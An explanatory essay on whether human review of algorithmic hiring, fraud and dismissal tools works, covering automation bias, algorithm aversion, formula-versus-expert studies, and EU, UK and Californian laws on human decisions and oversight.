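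Selective adherence can produce discrimination even if the tool treats everyone alike. Suppose a tool wrongly gives low scores to ten good teachers from a minority and ten from the majority. A head teacher reviews all 20 scores and overrides six for majority teachers but only two for minority teachers. She can cite these overrides as evidence that she thinks for herself, but eight good minority teachers still have a wrong rating, compared with four from the majority.

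A third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the effect may also be weaker among people who make such decisions for a living.

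Selective adherence doesn't explain the American results, because Wilson's participants followed recommendations that contradicted stereotypes about as readily as ones that matched them. The difference probably comes from the files the reviewers were given. A recommendation can settle a choice between equally good CVs in either direction. But if other evidence contradicts the recommendation, a reviewer has to decide which to believe, and a stereotype can affect that decision.

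### What hiring and lending professionals did

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in which the candidates really differed and a bad choice cost the reviewer money. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first asked 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and decided how much to return to someone who had lent them money.

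The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" version used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" version left both out. In the researchers' own checks, the generic version was right about job applicants 91% of the time, against 85% for the fair one, although they warn that their method may overstate how accurate either would be with new people.

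In the main experiment, 1,411 professionals in personnel and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some worked alone, while the others had advice from one of the two AIs, with plus and minus signs to show how each characteristic had affected the grade. The researchers paid all participants according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. They also told those who had the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

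Despite the warning, the professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight didn't prevent the AI's discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, probably because the professionals cared more about nationality. Before they started, they had rated gender the least important of six characteristics. Germans tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians tended to prefer Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own discriminatory preferences.

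The Commission's summaries give different impressions of how much the advice mattered. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasised that they followed fair and unfair systems equally often. Both can be true if the overseers rarely followed either system. The choice of AI still affected how they treated women, so advice that people mostly disregard can change who gets a job.

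*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) gives a more favourable picture, based on nearly 59,000 searches for candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. The portal's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact an average of about 23 people per job. Since 2023, they have received a list of recommended candidates first, which they can use or skip.

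The researchers measured fairness by dividing the share of qualified women who were selected by the share of qualified men who were selected. If recruiters contact 8% of the qualified women and 10% of the qualified men, the ratio is 0.8. By this measure, recruiters who searched by hand produced fairer lists than the AI. Recruiters who looked at the AI's list and then searched for more people produced the fairest lists.

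Jobindex's procedure differs from the American experiment in ways that probably help. Its recruiters can look beyond the recommended candidates, whereas Wilson's participants had only five CVs. The portal also hides names, photographs and gender, which makes stereotyping harder, though a CV may still give hints.

The Danish result is weaker evidence of cause and effect because recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often based on how difficult the job seemed and which industry it was in. Jobs where they used the list may therefore have differed from the others in ways that affected the balance of men and women. Kaya also works for Jobindex. But the study has the advantage over laboratory experiments of covering more than two years of real recruitment, and it gives some reason to think that a recommendation does less harm at the start of a search than when it is given at the final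 choice.

### Why some reviewers reject good advice

Reviewers can also give a tool too little weight, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) notes that people tend to under-use algorithmic recommendations, but sometimes rely on them too much and leave mistakes uncorrected.

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published the best-known demonstration of algorithm aversion in 2015. In one experiment, people used information from students' applications to forecast how well they had done on a business degree. Participants who had seen a statistical model make forecasts, some of them wrong, were less willing to bet on it than those who had not, even if they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. They seem to have forgiven a person's mistakes more readily than the model's.

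A reviewer who sees a tool make one absurd mistake may reject its good advice for weeks. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment rejected 15% of the recommendations from a tool that was almost always right, which shows how much good advice can be lost this way. In another experiment, cited by Kaya and Bogers, recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than the same kind of recommendations from AI.

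Snow's interviews with public officials in *From Satisficing to Artificing* suggested that most combined the tool's output with their own judgement. The next most common response was to ignore the tool, and deferring to it was rare. These accounts should be treated with caution, because people who defer without realising it won't report it in an interview. Some of Wilson's participants dismissed the recommendations and followed them anyway.

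These results conflict less than they seem to. People seem most likely to follow a recommendation when the candidates are closely matched and the reviewer has little time and no strong view. They are more likely to reject it when they have seen the tool fail or when it contradicts something they already believe. That belief may rest on a fact the tool lacks, such as the candidate having worked well as a cashier for three summers, or it may be a prejudice. An employer can't tell which from the override rate, because it counts both the same way.

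### Disagreeing without overriding

A reviewer may also decide that the tool is wrong and still approve its output. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants put their company's interests before their own view of what was fair. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the tool. Only 13 people took part in that stage, but their answers suggest that improving reviewers' judgement won't be enough to solve this problem.

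One reason reviewers accept a recommendation is that overriding it takes longer. Suppose that Marta, who reviews drivers' accounts flagged for fraud, has 100 cases in a working day of seven and a half hours, or four and a half minutes for each. Closing an account takes one click. An override takes 20 minutes, because she has to call the driver, check what he tells her and write a justification. Each override takes the time she has for more than four cases. Even if her manager never discourages overrides, he will notice that she finishes fewer cases than her colleagues.

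Fear of blame may have a stronger effect. Let q be Marta's own estimate of the probability that a driver is honest. Suppose a mistake causes her 10 units of trouble if her manager finds out about it, and writing a justification costs her 1. The platform discovers every fraudster she lets through, because it loses money. It discovers only one in five of the honest drivers she removes, because the others give up. Her expected trouble is:

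closing the account: q × 0.2 × 10

keeping it open: (1 − q) × 10 + 1

Keeping the account open causes the reviewer less trouble only if she thinks the chance that the driver is honest is above 11/12, or about 92%. If she puts it at 80%, she is safer closing his account, even though she believes the software is probably wrong. Her approval is then recorded as another case where a person agreed with the software.

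If Marta had to justify both decisions, or neither, the threshold would fall only to about 83%. Most of the pressure in this example comes from her manager seeing one kind of mistake much more often than the other. The numbers are invented, and some reviewers will accept a lot of trouble to protect an honest driver. But an employer can create this pressure without telling anyone to follow the software, much as Houston gave principals a reason to match their ratings to teachers' scores.

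An override is harder to defend when nobody can explain the score. Suppose Marta knows that police closed a road on the day of a detour that the software flagged as suspicious. The closure may explain the whole flag, unless the software already accounted for it, in which case correcting the score would count it twice. When her manager asks why she knows better than a system that uses dozens of rules, she can describe the closure but can't show that the software didn't account for it.

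Explanations help with this, but they don't settle how much freedom a reviewer has. The European professionals could see how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, but still wanted to know when to override it. Marta would need to know whether a closed road is a good enough reason to keep an account open, and whether her manager will support her if she is wrong.

### Feeling in control

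Many reviewers don't think a tool's recommendations put pressure on them. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiting professionals in late 2025 about their use of generative AI, meaning chatbots and similar tools that produce text. The recruiters overwhelmingly said that they alone controlled their hiring decisions.

Their descriptions of the work often suggested otherwise. One used an AI agent to screen applicants and said she could move the 15% it approved to the next stage "almost blindly". Another saw no need to double-check which applicants her AI filter removed. A third gave hiring managers AI summaries of his interviews and said people very rarely went back to the transcripts.

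AI also influenced some decisions before it made any recommendation. One director of recruitment had Google's chatbot Gemini transcribe his conversations with hiring managers and use them to draft job requirements, interview questions and scoring guides. A recruiter who uses these guides can reject every AI recommendation about a candidate and still judge him by standards the AI drafted. She can't easily override those standards, because nobody presents them to her as a decision.

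The influence wasn't always bad. One chief executive was reluctant to hire an applicant because someone on her team already knew the woman, which had nothing to do with the applicant's ability. ChatGPT put the applicant on the shortlist, she did very well in the assessments, and she got the job.

Several participants had little choice about using AI. One said that using it to be more productive would be a company goal for the following year, and that her employer had asked each employee to find ways to use it more. Participants described pressure to adopt AI, but not penalties for overriding it. Still, an employee whose goals include using more AI has a reason not to mention how often she rejects its output.

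Other recruiters looked for ways to keep their own judgement relevant. They distrusted CVs that matched a job too well, because applicants could have written them with AI. Instead, they relied on gut instinct and an applicant's fit with the company's culture. Surati and colleagues warn that this may bring back the biases that many of these recruiters hoped AI would remove.

The 22 people can't represent recruiters in general. The researchers contacted 560 people through LinkedIn, interviewed 19 of them, and chose only people who already used generative AI in hiring. The interviews are better evidence of how someone can feel in control while checking very little than of how common this is.

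### Blame without control

The recruiter who passed on the AI agent's choices "almost blindly" said she still felt in control because she was responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has argued that in this kind of arrangement, a person can be responsible for an automated system while having little control over it. Elish calls a person who takes the blame when such a system fails a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the person protects the reputation of the system and the organisation behind it.

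One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, after which much of the blame fell on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but the light on their control panel showed only that the system had signalled the valve to close. The operators made serious mistakes, partly because the equipment misled them about the state of the plant.

Marta could end up in the same position. If a newspaper reports that the platform has removed hundreds of honest drivers, the company can truthfully say that an employee approved every closure. The public then blames careless staff rather than the workload of 100 cases a day or the score that nobody could explain.

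This seems to contradict the earlier calculation, in which she was safer following the software, but the two risks differ in timing. If she wrongly keeps a fraudster's account open, her manager hears about it within weeks and the mistake is clearly hers. Wrongly closing an honest driver's account probably has no consequences for her, unless a scandal or a court case exposes all her approvals years later. A reviewer with a target to meet this afternoon will probably worry more about missing a fraudster.

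Elish's argument doesn't excuse every reviewer. If Marta had enough time, could see the driver's trip history and was free to keep the account open, but approved the closure without looking, she deserves a good part of the blame. Blaming her is much less fair if her employer gave her four and a half minutes, hid the reasons for the score and questioned only her overrides.

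## Whether human judgement is worth protecting

When a reviewer approves a tool's output without looking, it matters mainly if looking would have led to a better decision. Some researchers think it often wouldn't, and that employers should rarely or never let people change a good tool's output. Their argument has four steps:

1. People judge one another inconsistently and with bias.
2. A simple statistical rule usually predicts better than an expert who has the same information.
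3. An expert who overrides the rule therefore tends to add more mistakes than she removes.
4. If the rule is biased too, its bias is easier to test for than a manager's.

### Formulas against experts

In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) distinguish two ways of making a prediction about someone. In the clinical method, a person weighs the evidence in her head, perhaps after talking to colleagues. In the mechanical method, an equation or another fixed procedure combines the evidence.

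*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies that had used both a formula and expert judgement to make predictions about workers or students. With one possible exception, the expert could see everything the formula used, and often had extra information. The figures in the table are correlations between the prediction and the outcome, so 0 means useless and 1 means perfect. The cautious estimate allows for a formula working less well on new people than on the people it was fitted to.

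| Outcome | Formula | Formula (cautious estimate) | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade average | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results, such as finishing a degree | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

For job performance, the formula's correlation is more than 50% higher than the expert's. If predictions and performance follow bell curves, an employer choosing between two random applicants would pick the better one about 64% of the time using the formula and about 59% using the expert. That gain is valuable to a company that hires thousands of people. But using the formula would still lead to the wrong choice more than a third of the time, and on the cautious estimate it has no advantage over the expert for advancement or for the last group of academic results.

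Kuncel and colleagues think the most likely reason for the gap is that experts are inconsistent. An assessor may give a test score a lot of weight for one candidate and almost none for the next. A standard equation from research on judgement, simplified here by assuming that the expert's usual weights are as good as the formula's, shows the effect:

r = R × S + C × √(1 − R²) × √(1 − S²)

R is the formula's accuracy, r is the expert's, and S is how consistently she sticks to her usual weights. C measures her insight, as the correlation between her departures from those weights and the part of people's performance that the formula can't predict. If R is 0.44, S is 0.64 and C is zero, her accuracy is 0.28. To match the formula at that consistency, she would need a C of about 0.23. Earlier research typically found C to be zero or very small. It also found that a formula built from an expert's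 own past ratings usually predicts better than the expert does.

This strongly supports the second step, but many of the formulas were very simple. Some just added up the scores with equal weights, which an employer could do on paper. The result doesn't show that a commercial tool with hundreds of features, trained on other employers' choices, will beat a particular manager, and someone would have to test that tool to find out.

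Newer evidence also supports the first step. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports from a field experiment that human recruiters' assessments showed several cognitive biases that the AI's did not.

### Managers who overruled a test

Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li tested the third step in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018). They studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire whom they liked. After the firms introduced it, new employees stayed about 15% longer.

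The researchers then counted exceptions, in which a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Managers who made more exceptions, from similar pools of applicants, ended up with employees who left sooner. Green applicants whom managers first passed over and hired later also tended to stay longer than the yellow ones hired ahead of them. Exceptions based on good private information should have improved results, so the managers seem to have been mistaken or biased more often than well informed.

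*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes an experiment at a large company hiring software engineers. The company trained an algorithm on past applications to predict who would receive an offer. The algorithm estimated that roughly 800 of about 40,000 new applicants had at least a 10% chance of an offer. The company automatically interviewed a random half of these applicants and had its usual screeners decide whether to interview the rest. The interviewers didn't know about the experiment.

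About 30% of the algorithm's picks were people the screeners would have rejected. When the company interviewed such candidates anyway, 37% passed and received an offer. They were 14% more likely to pass than candidates whom both the algorithm and the screeners chose, and once hired they produced more code. Many had unusual backgrounds, such as no referral, no previous job or a degree from a less prestigious college. The 2020 version of the paper is an unfinished draft with some comparisons left blank, so the exact figures are tentative.

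Cowgill also asked screeners to rate the algorithm's picks from 1 to 5. Their ratings predicted interview results somewhat, but added no predictive power once he accounted for the algorithm's ranking. But the screeners knew that the algorithm had approved these people, and they agreed with it 85% of the time when told its choice, compared with 60% when they weren't. The ratings therefore don't reliably show what screeners could contribute on their own.

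### Letting AI ask the questions

The largest recent trial, often cited in favour of automation, left the hiring decisions to people. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines. The company received about 70,000 applications and randomly assigned eligible applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. In every group, a human recruiter then reviewed the interview and a standardised test and decided whether to make an offer.

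Of every 1,000 applicants assigned to the AI, 97 received an offer, compared with 87 of those assigned to a person, which is the 12% increase reported in the headlines. A month after starting, 54 of every 1,000 in the AI group were still in the job, compared with 46 in the other group. Of the company's recruiters who were surveyed, 48% had expected the AI to lower retention and only 13% had expected it to raise it.

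The AI seems to have collected more useful information. It covered a median of nine topics per interview, while human interviewers covered five and more often ended an interview early. This complicates Kuncel and colleagues' conclusion that people are good at gathering information and bad at combining it, because in this trial the software did some of the gathering better and left the combining to people.

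Part of the gain may instead have come from how recruiters reviewed the interviews. Recruiters in the human-led group assessed interviews they had conducted themselves, while those in the AI group assessed recordings of interviews they hadn't conducted. They also took about twice as long to review AI-led interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. The trial can't separate the effect of a better interview from that of a more careful review.

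Technical faults affected 7% of the AI's interviews, and 5% of applicants stopped the interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company. In Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job*, he says the more nuanced evaluation of candidates cannot yet be left entirely to AI.

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka and Palikot, 2025) found a similar benefit in two smaller experiments. Candidates shortlisted with the help of an AI interview passed the final human interview 17.5 to 20 percentage points more often than those shortlisted from résumés alone. The standard errors were 8.5 and 11.8 points, so the true gains could be much smaller. Three-quarters of the people invited to the AI interview never completed it, and their applications, however good, went no further by that route.

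### What counted as a better decision

Each of the four main studies had to choose a measure of success, and none could measure merit directly.

| Study | Comparison | "Better" meant |
|---|---|---|
| Kuncel and colleagues | Formulas and experts | Higher correlation with supervisors' ratings, advancement, training results or academic results |
| Hoffman, Kahn and Li | Managers who made more or fewer exceptions | Employees stayed longer |
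| Cowgill | An algorithm's picks and human screeners' | Passing interviews, accepting offers, writing more code |
| Jabarian and Henkel | AI and human interviewers | More offers from recruiters, more people starting and staying a month |

Several of these measures are human judgements. If supervisors give higher ratings to people who resemble them, a formula that predicts the ratings well will favour those people too. Cowgill judged the algorithm partly by whether its picks impressed the company's interviewers. Such results depend on human judgement, so it would be odd to cite them as proof that human judgement is worthless.

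Length of service is a more objective measure, but it can still rank the wrong person higher. A call-centre worker who handles customers very well and leaves after five months for a better job counts as a worse hire than a mediocre colleague who stays for two years. Hoffman, Kahn and Li looked at output for some of the workers and found no sign that managers were choosing people who would produce more but leave sooner. In a revised version of their study, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) similarly report that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

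These checks make it less likely that the results are due to a bad measure. They don't remove the problem for employers who use a worse measure, such as recruiters' past choices.

### Facts the tool doesn't have

The psychologist Paul Meehl, a leading defender of formulas, gave a famous example of when to ignore one. A formula predicts that a man will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should override the formula.

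The danger is that people see broken-leg cases where there are none. If a tool is right in 85 of 100 yes-or-no decisions and a reviewer overrides it 20 times, she must be right in more than 10 of those cases to improve accuracy. If she is right in only eight, accuracy falls to 81%. If a colleague overrides it five times, each time because of a specific fact, and is right in four cases, accuracy rises to 88%. The recruiters whose overrides Collins criticised had no such facts to justify them.

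The same limit applies to much of the evidence for the third step. Cowgill found no group of candidates for whom the screeners' judgement worked better than the algorithm's, which is good evidence against the view that people must be better at judging unusual applicants. But his screeners read the same résumés as the algorithm, so the study did not test the judgement of people who had worked with the applicants.

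An employer can sometimes put that kind of knowledge into the formula. The branch manager could rate the applicant's work from 1 to 5, and the software could count the rating along with the test score. One study pooled by Kuncel and colleagues did this with supervisors' evaluations of future military officers, and the formula predicted better than a panel of assessors (0.47 against 0.38). This works for knowledge that comes up regularly, such as how good someone is with customers, but nobody builds a field for one-off problems such as a broken scanner or a school where somebody may have changed the pupils' answers.

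The averages in these studies can't show how many such exceptions managers got right. If 70 of 100 exceptions turn out badly and 30 turn out well, a company that bans all exceptions improves its average but loses the 30 good ones. It would do better to find out what those 30 had in common, which it can do only if managers write down their reasons.

### Finding bias and repeating mistakes

The fourth step is the most surprising, since modern algorithms are so hard to understand. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues point out in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) that people can test an algorithm without understanding its code. An investigator can change one detail of a résumé and submit it again, as researchers did with applicants' names. She can also ask what outcome the developers trained the tool to predict and what data they used. But no one can rerun a manager's past decision,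 and the manager may not know why he made it.

This is a real advantage, but Kleinberg and colleagues say it depends on rules that require companies to keep the data and let others examine it. Without such rules, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect. The plaintiffs suing Workday could not get the company's bias-testing data, so its software is not yet much easier for them to examine than a manager's decisions.

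A tool that many employers share can also shut the same people out everywhere, even if it makes fewer mistakes than each employer's recruiters did. Suppose ten employers consider the same 100 suitable applicants. The recruiters at each employer wrongly reject 40 of them, but not the same 40, while a shared tool rejects only 30. Every employer is better off with the tool, but if it rejects the same 30 people each time, those people get no interviews with any of the ten.

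Human recruiters share prejudices, so their mistakes overlap too, and the real difference would be smaller. Sharing an algorithm may hurt employers as well as applicants, because it removes the independent second look that can find someone the first one missed. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that firms can make worse hires overall when they share an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own method.

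Inconsistent people also help algorithms improve. Cowgill argues that his algorithm could discover good candidates with unusual backgrounds because screeners had occasionally let such people through. If screeners had always rejected these candidates, the training data would have contained no evidence that they could succeed. A company that makes everyone follow the tool loses this source of new evidence, unless it interviews some rejected applicants at random. Cowgill thinks such planned experiments would be more efficient than relying on screeners' inconsistency.

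### What accuracy leaves out

Some mistakes are worse than others, but counting correct decisions treats them all as equally bad. Perhaps closing an honest driver's account is four times as bad as leaving a fraudster's open. A reviewer who thinks there is a 25% chance that a driver is honest should then keep the account open, even though she expects to be wrong three times out of four. Most of these overrides would count as mistakes in a study of accuracy. The platform could build the same ratio into its threshold for closing accounts, but somebody has to choose that ratio, because it can't be derived from past data.

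Daniel Solove and Hideyuki Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), object to treating software as an unbiased version of a human decision-maker. They argue that algorithms rely too heavily on what organisations can count, and that much of human life is hard to count. For example, it is easy to record a 14-month gap on a résumé, but harder to account for the reason, such as the applicant caring for her father. They also think that emotion and moral judgement are part of making good decisions, even though they cause many of people's worst ones.

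But a recruiter with 100 files to read will probably also see just a gap. Solove and Matsumi think people often supervise algorithms badly, so they don't claim that adding a person fixes the problem. Their argument is a good reason to be careful about which decisions to automate, but it does little to justify a hurried human check.

Rubel, Castro and Pham argue from respect for persons that a dismissed teacher has a claim to understand her score. They ask whether people could reasonably endorse the system that judges them. That depends on how reliable the system is, how much they stand to lose, and whether it holds them responsible for things they can't control. A teacher could accept that her district makes some mistakes, but she would have much less reason to accept losing her job over another school's test results when she can't check the calculation.

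The same three philosophers use the term "agency laundering" for one way organisations avoid responsibility. An organisation hands a decision it controls to a process, presents the process as neutral or objective, and so hides its own part in the outcome. In the supermarket example, the company set its threshold at 63 because its recruiters had time to read only about 1,000 files. If its email says "our assessment found you unsuitable", the company is presenting its own staffing decision as a fact about the applicant.

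Agency laundering leaves nobody to blame, unlike the moral crumple zone, where a junior employee takes the blame. A company can use a tool without laundering its agency, since the supermarket could admit that it had too many applicants and explain how it chose. A manager can do something much like agency laundering without software, by saying that "the committee" decided. The argument is therefore that an organisation must answer for its decisions, which is not quite the same as having a person make each one.

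### A right to a human decision

A more direct argument for human involvement is that people should be able to put their case to someone who can change the decision. This partly helps with accuracy, because a packer can mention the broken scanner. But she might also say that the target is unfair to pregnant workers, who need more breaks. Software can accept a corrected number, but it can't decide that she has a point and that the company should change the rule. A junior personnel officer often can't either, so the right to be heard does little unless the person who hears her has the authority to act on what she says.

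Applicants seem to value human review. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a literature review, cites two studies by Zhou and colleagues in which people thought better of an organisation when a manager reviewed an AI's rejection, but warns that favourable reactions don't prove that outcomes are equal or legal. An employer might win the same goodwill with a review that never changes a decision.

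In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq doubts that there is a general right to a human decision. He concludes that none of the possible justifications he considers supports one, whether accuracy, a person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for individual treatment, or wider harms to society. Human decision-makers, including busy recruiters, often give no reasons and don't hear from the people affected. Huq would usually prefer an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision.

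In the narrow statistical sense, a fraud score is calibrated if about 90% of the drivers who score 90% are fraudsters. Huq's right would cover more than statistical calibration, including concerns about discrimination and privacy. But even if the score is perfectly calibrated, about one in ten of the drivers who score 90% are honest, and an honest driver needs a way to show that he is an exception, which the score's accuracy on average doesn't give him.

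In *Robophobia* (2022), Andrew Keane Woods argues that such worries often reflect a double standard. People tolerate large risks from one another but almost none from machines, he says, and so choose human decision-makers even when automated ones are better. This is a fair challenge to anyone who cites a tool's mistakes without comparing them with the manager's.

Some extra suspicion of these tools is still reasonable, because a bad tool can affect applicants at hundreds of companies, while a bad manager affects a few dozen people. Woods's argument is also about who or what should make the initial decision, so an employer could accept it, let the software decide, and still give people a hearing afterwards.

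A person's claim to that hearing is stronger when she has more to lose and when she might have information the tool lacks. If the hospital group gave each of its 900 rejected applicants 20 minutes, it would spend 300 hours, mostly on people who were unsuitable and have other jobs to apply for. A warehouse worker facing dismissal may lose her income, and she is often the only person who remembers why the scanner recorded nothing. For her, an hour with a manager who can cancel the dismissal is a small request.

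## Laws that require a human decision, an explanation or an audit

Legislators have mostly required that a person make the decision, that the organisation explain it, or that somebody audit the tool. Few laws go further and entitle, for example, a warehouse worker to an hour with a manager who can cancel her dismissal.

A law that requires a human decision does little for an applicant, employee or student if the reviewer can click "approve" without looking at the case. They need meaningful human review, by someone with the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different decision. Several of the laws below cover competence and authority, but none sets a minimum review time.

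### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. An organisation may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the decision.

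Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* describes the word "solely" as a long-standing concern. An employer might try to escape Article 22 by adding a person who approves everything. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, made this harder.

A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The Court held that calculating the score could itself be an automated decision, because lenders relied on it so heavily. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases".

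The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender counted as making a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the lender generally couldn't, because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it. Job applicants face the same problem when a software company scores them and an employer rejects them.

It is uncertain how far the ruling applies to hiring. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, notes that the ruling rested on a factual finding about what lenders did. That finding would be harder to make about an employer. The supermarket with 10,000 applicants for 100 places rejects 99% of them whatever its software does, so showing that nearly everyone with a low score was turned down isn't enough. A court would have to compare them with the high scorers, or find out how often recruiters interviewed anyone below the cutoff. The argument about a gap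 is also weaker if the employer runs the scoring itself, since it then has the information to explain the result.

In 2026, the EU considered simplifying its digital laws. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a draft compromise between member states no longer included a proposal to weaken Article 22.

### Britain's looser rule

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with provisions that make it clearer what counts as a human decision. They took effect in February 2026. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so an employer can't rely on a manager's signature alone. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision depended on profiling.

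But failing the test now has milder consequences in Britain. The EU prohibits solely automated dismissals unless an exception applies. A British employer can generally dismiss a worker this way if it tells her about the decision, lets her respond, offers human intervention and allows her to contest the result. Britain still has stricter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

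This means that the software may dismiss a packer whose scanner broke before a person listens to her. She could still get her job back, but she has to know about the right, use it and manage without pay in the meantime. The change is easier to defend in the case of the hospital group with 900 rejected applicants, because it would need to review only those who asked.

### Automation bias in the AI Act

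The EU's AI Act sorts systems by risk. It bans some practices outright and imposes detailed duties on listed high-risk uses (Smuha, 2025, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*). These uses include filtering job applications, evaluating workers and informing decisions about dismissal.

Article 14 of the AI Act is unusual because it names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The maker of a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can remain aware of this tendency, understand the system's limits, and disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the employer to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An introductory passage reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* makes the maker responsible for their competence too.

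The experiments on automation give some reason to doubt that awareness will be enough. Students in the flight simulator and European professionals choosing applicants followed bad advice despite warnings. An employer could satisfy a narrow reading of Article 14 with a training video and an override button, but its reviewers might check no more than before.

A broader reading would also consider workload and whether reviewers ever use the button. The Act doesn't settle which reading is right. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article in the law-firm newsletter In Principle, finds the general call for human oversight clear but companies' specific duties much less clear.

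Employers also have more time to prepare, because the EU postponed the duties for these uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Its governments confirmed their agreement on the changes on 13 May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026), and the amended law took effect that July. Until December 2027, Article 22 remains the main EU-wide protection for most employees and applicants.

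### A stronger right for platform workers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, should give people who work through apps more protection. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. It also bans certain uses of data, such as predicting whether someone will join a union. Its rules on software cover self-employed couriers and drivers as well as employees.

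The directive comes closer than the AI Act to describing a review that could change a decision. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, and these staff must have the competence, training and authority to override the systems' decisions. Platforms may not dismiss or punish them for doing so. This protection would help Marta, the reviewer who found it safer to close a driver's account than to defend keeping it open, although it wouldn't reduce her caseload.

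A driver who loses his account must get written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. He can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision infringed his rights, the platform must correct it, or compensate him if it can no longer be corrected. Written reasons alone would have helped most of the Uber drivers in the Amsterdam case considerably.

But an EU directive binds governments, which must first write it into national law, and the deadline for this one was 2 December 2026. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports that by late November only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, and that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that about half of the 24 remaining member states were debating legislation. Both accounts come from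 Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation that supports the directive, but they are easy to check against the official record.

On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*. The Commission can take late governments to court, and the court may fine them. In 2025 Germany had to pay €34 million for adopting a different directive late. Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting because they hope the EU will weaken the rules, as employers' groups have requested.

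In the meantime, a courier in Germany generally can't enforce the directive against a private platform. He can still use Article 22, but would first have to persuade a court that no person had really made the decision.

### California's No Robo Bosses Act

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026, has one threshold for solely automated decisions and a second for employers that rely "primarily" on a tool. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

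The final law, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision tool to discipline or dismiss an employee. If an employer relies primarily on the tool, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer must not use the tool's output if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also give the employee a separate written notice that the tool was the primary basis for the decision and that a person corroborated its output. The employee can then ask for a description of the data about them that the tool used.

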